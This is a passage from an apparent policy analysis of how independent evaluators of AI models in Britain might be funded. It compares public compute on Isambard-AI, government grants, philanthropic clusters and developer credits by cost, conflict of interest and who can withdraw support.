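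Public budgets also end. Under Schedule 4, the grant for Isambard-AI ends in December 2029, with a possible one-year extension. By then the design of its chips will be about six years old, and the largest open models may need many more of these chips.

Suppliers have less influence, though they aren't neutral. NVIDIA made Isambard-AI's chips and has invested in OpenAI. Among the companies that rent out GPUs, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A cloud company can close an evaluator's account the same day, while a company that has sold a machine to a university can't easily stop a particular test on it. This is a good reason to prefer publicly owned machines.

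It is unclear whether depending on the government is a smaller conflict of interest than depending on the company under test. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely on AI companies for continuing business have an incentive to assess them favourably. They cite a review of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that governments tend to be more involved where the risks are high and the information is sensitive, but also suggests that too much government involvement can make audits less efficient. Because the review describes what other industries chose, it is only indirect evidence that public money makes auditors more honest.

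The answer probably depends on whose model it is. BIST has no obvious stake in a good score for Kimi K3. A Western government might even welcome a bad score for a Chinese model, so an evaluator could feel pressure to exaggerate its dangers. The conflict of interest is much worse if the evaluator tests the British open-weight model that companies are training on Isambard-AI, because the government wants that model to succeed. American closed models fall in between. The government has no stake in Claude's reputation, but ministers who have just negotiated access to American models may not welcome a hostile report about one.

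Anthropic can cut off an evaluator's access to Claude but can't stop her from testing GPT or Kimi K3, whereas the ministry could end all her work on Isambard-AI at once. The ministry has less reason than a developer to want a particular result, but a group that relies on one public machine is more exposed to a single decision. A modest budget for renting GPUs elsewhere would limit the damage.

### What else could the money buy?

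By the estimate given earlier, 10,000 GPU-hours on a fully occupied Isambard-AI cost the public roughly £12,000, or $16,000 at $1.33 to the pound. That sum would rent about 5,300 GPU-hours at $3 each. For evaluating open models, public compute therefore provides nearly twice as many GPU-hours for the same money, as long as the machine stays busy. For closed models, cash is much better because evaluators have to pay for API access, which an allocation of GPU-hours doesn't cover.

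Cash can also pay salaries, and an evaluator can spend it on the day of a release. The government already awards cash through the Alignment Project. DSIT published a standard agreement for its own grants, and applicants funded by the project's other funders may get different terms. Having several funders protects researchers somewhat if one loses interest, although each grant still has its own funder and end date. Thurnherr and colleagues expect grants to outside groups to encourage experiments and replication but weaken quality control.

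Philanthropy is a third option. *TamperBench*, for example, used the Center for AI Safety's cluster. A non-profit can give evaluators priority without weighing them against cancer researchers, and it doesn't have to serve an industrial strategy. But *TamperBench* mostly attacked small models, and a charity would struggle to justify buying the hundreds of GPUs needed to fully fine-tune Kimi K3 if evaluators used them only occasionally.

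Credits from developers are often the cheapest way to test a closed model. They also suit a group that studies open models on a public machine, as Geodesic Research did, and needs a closed model only for supporting work. But when the closed model is the one being tested, its developer is funding the evaluation and can withdraw the credits.

| Source of support | Open models | Closed models | Who can withdraw it |
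|---|---|---|---|
| Public allocation | Large tests, study of internals and full fine-tuning | Supporting work only | The ministry, UKRI or the machine's operator |
| Government cash grant | Rented GPUs, at a higher price per hour | API fees, if the developer permits the test | The funder; a cloud company or developer can also close the account |
| Philanthropic cluster | Attacks on small and medium-sized models | Supporting work only | The non-profit or its donors |
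| Developer's credits | Little, unless the developer also hosts open models | API use on the developer's terms | The developer |

If UKRI halved evaluators' GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, it would free time for other researchers but save almost no money, because the machine is already built. For future machines, the British government can still choose between spending on computing and spending on evaluators' salaries. It has committed £1 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, according to UKRI. One per cent of that, £10 million, could employ 20 evaluators for five years at £100,000 a year each.
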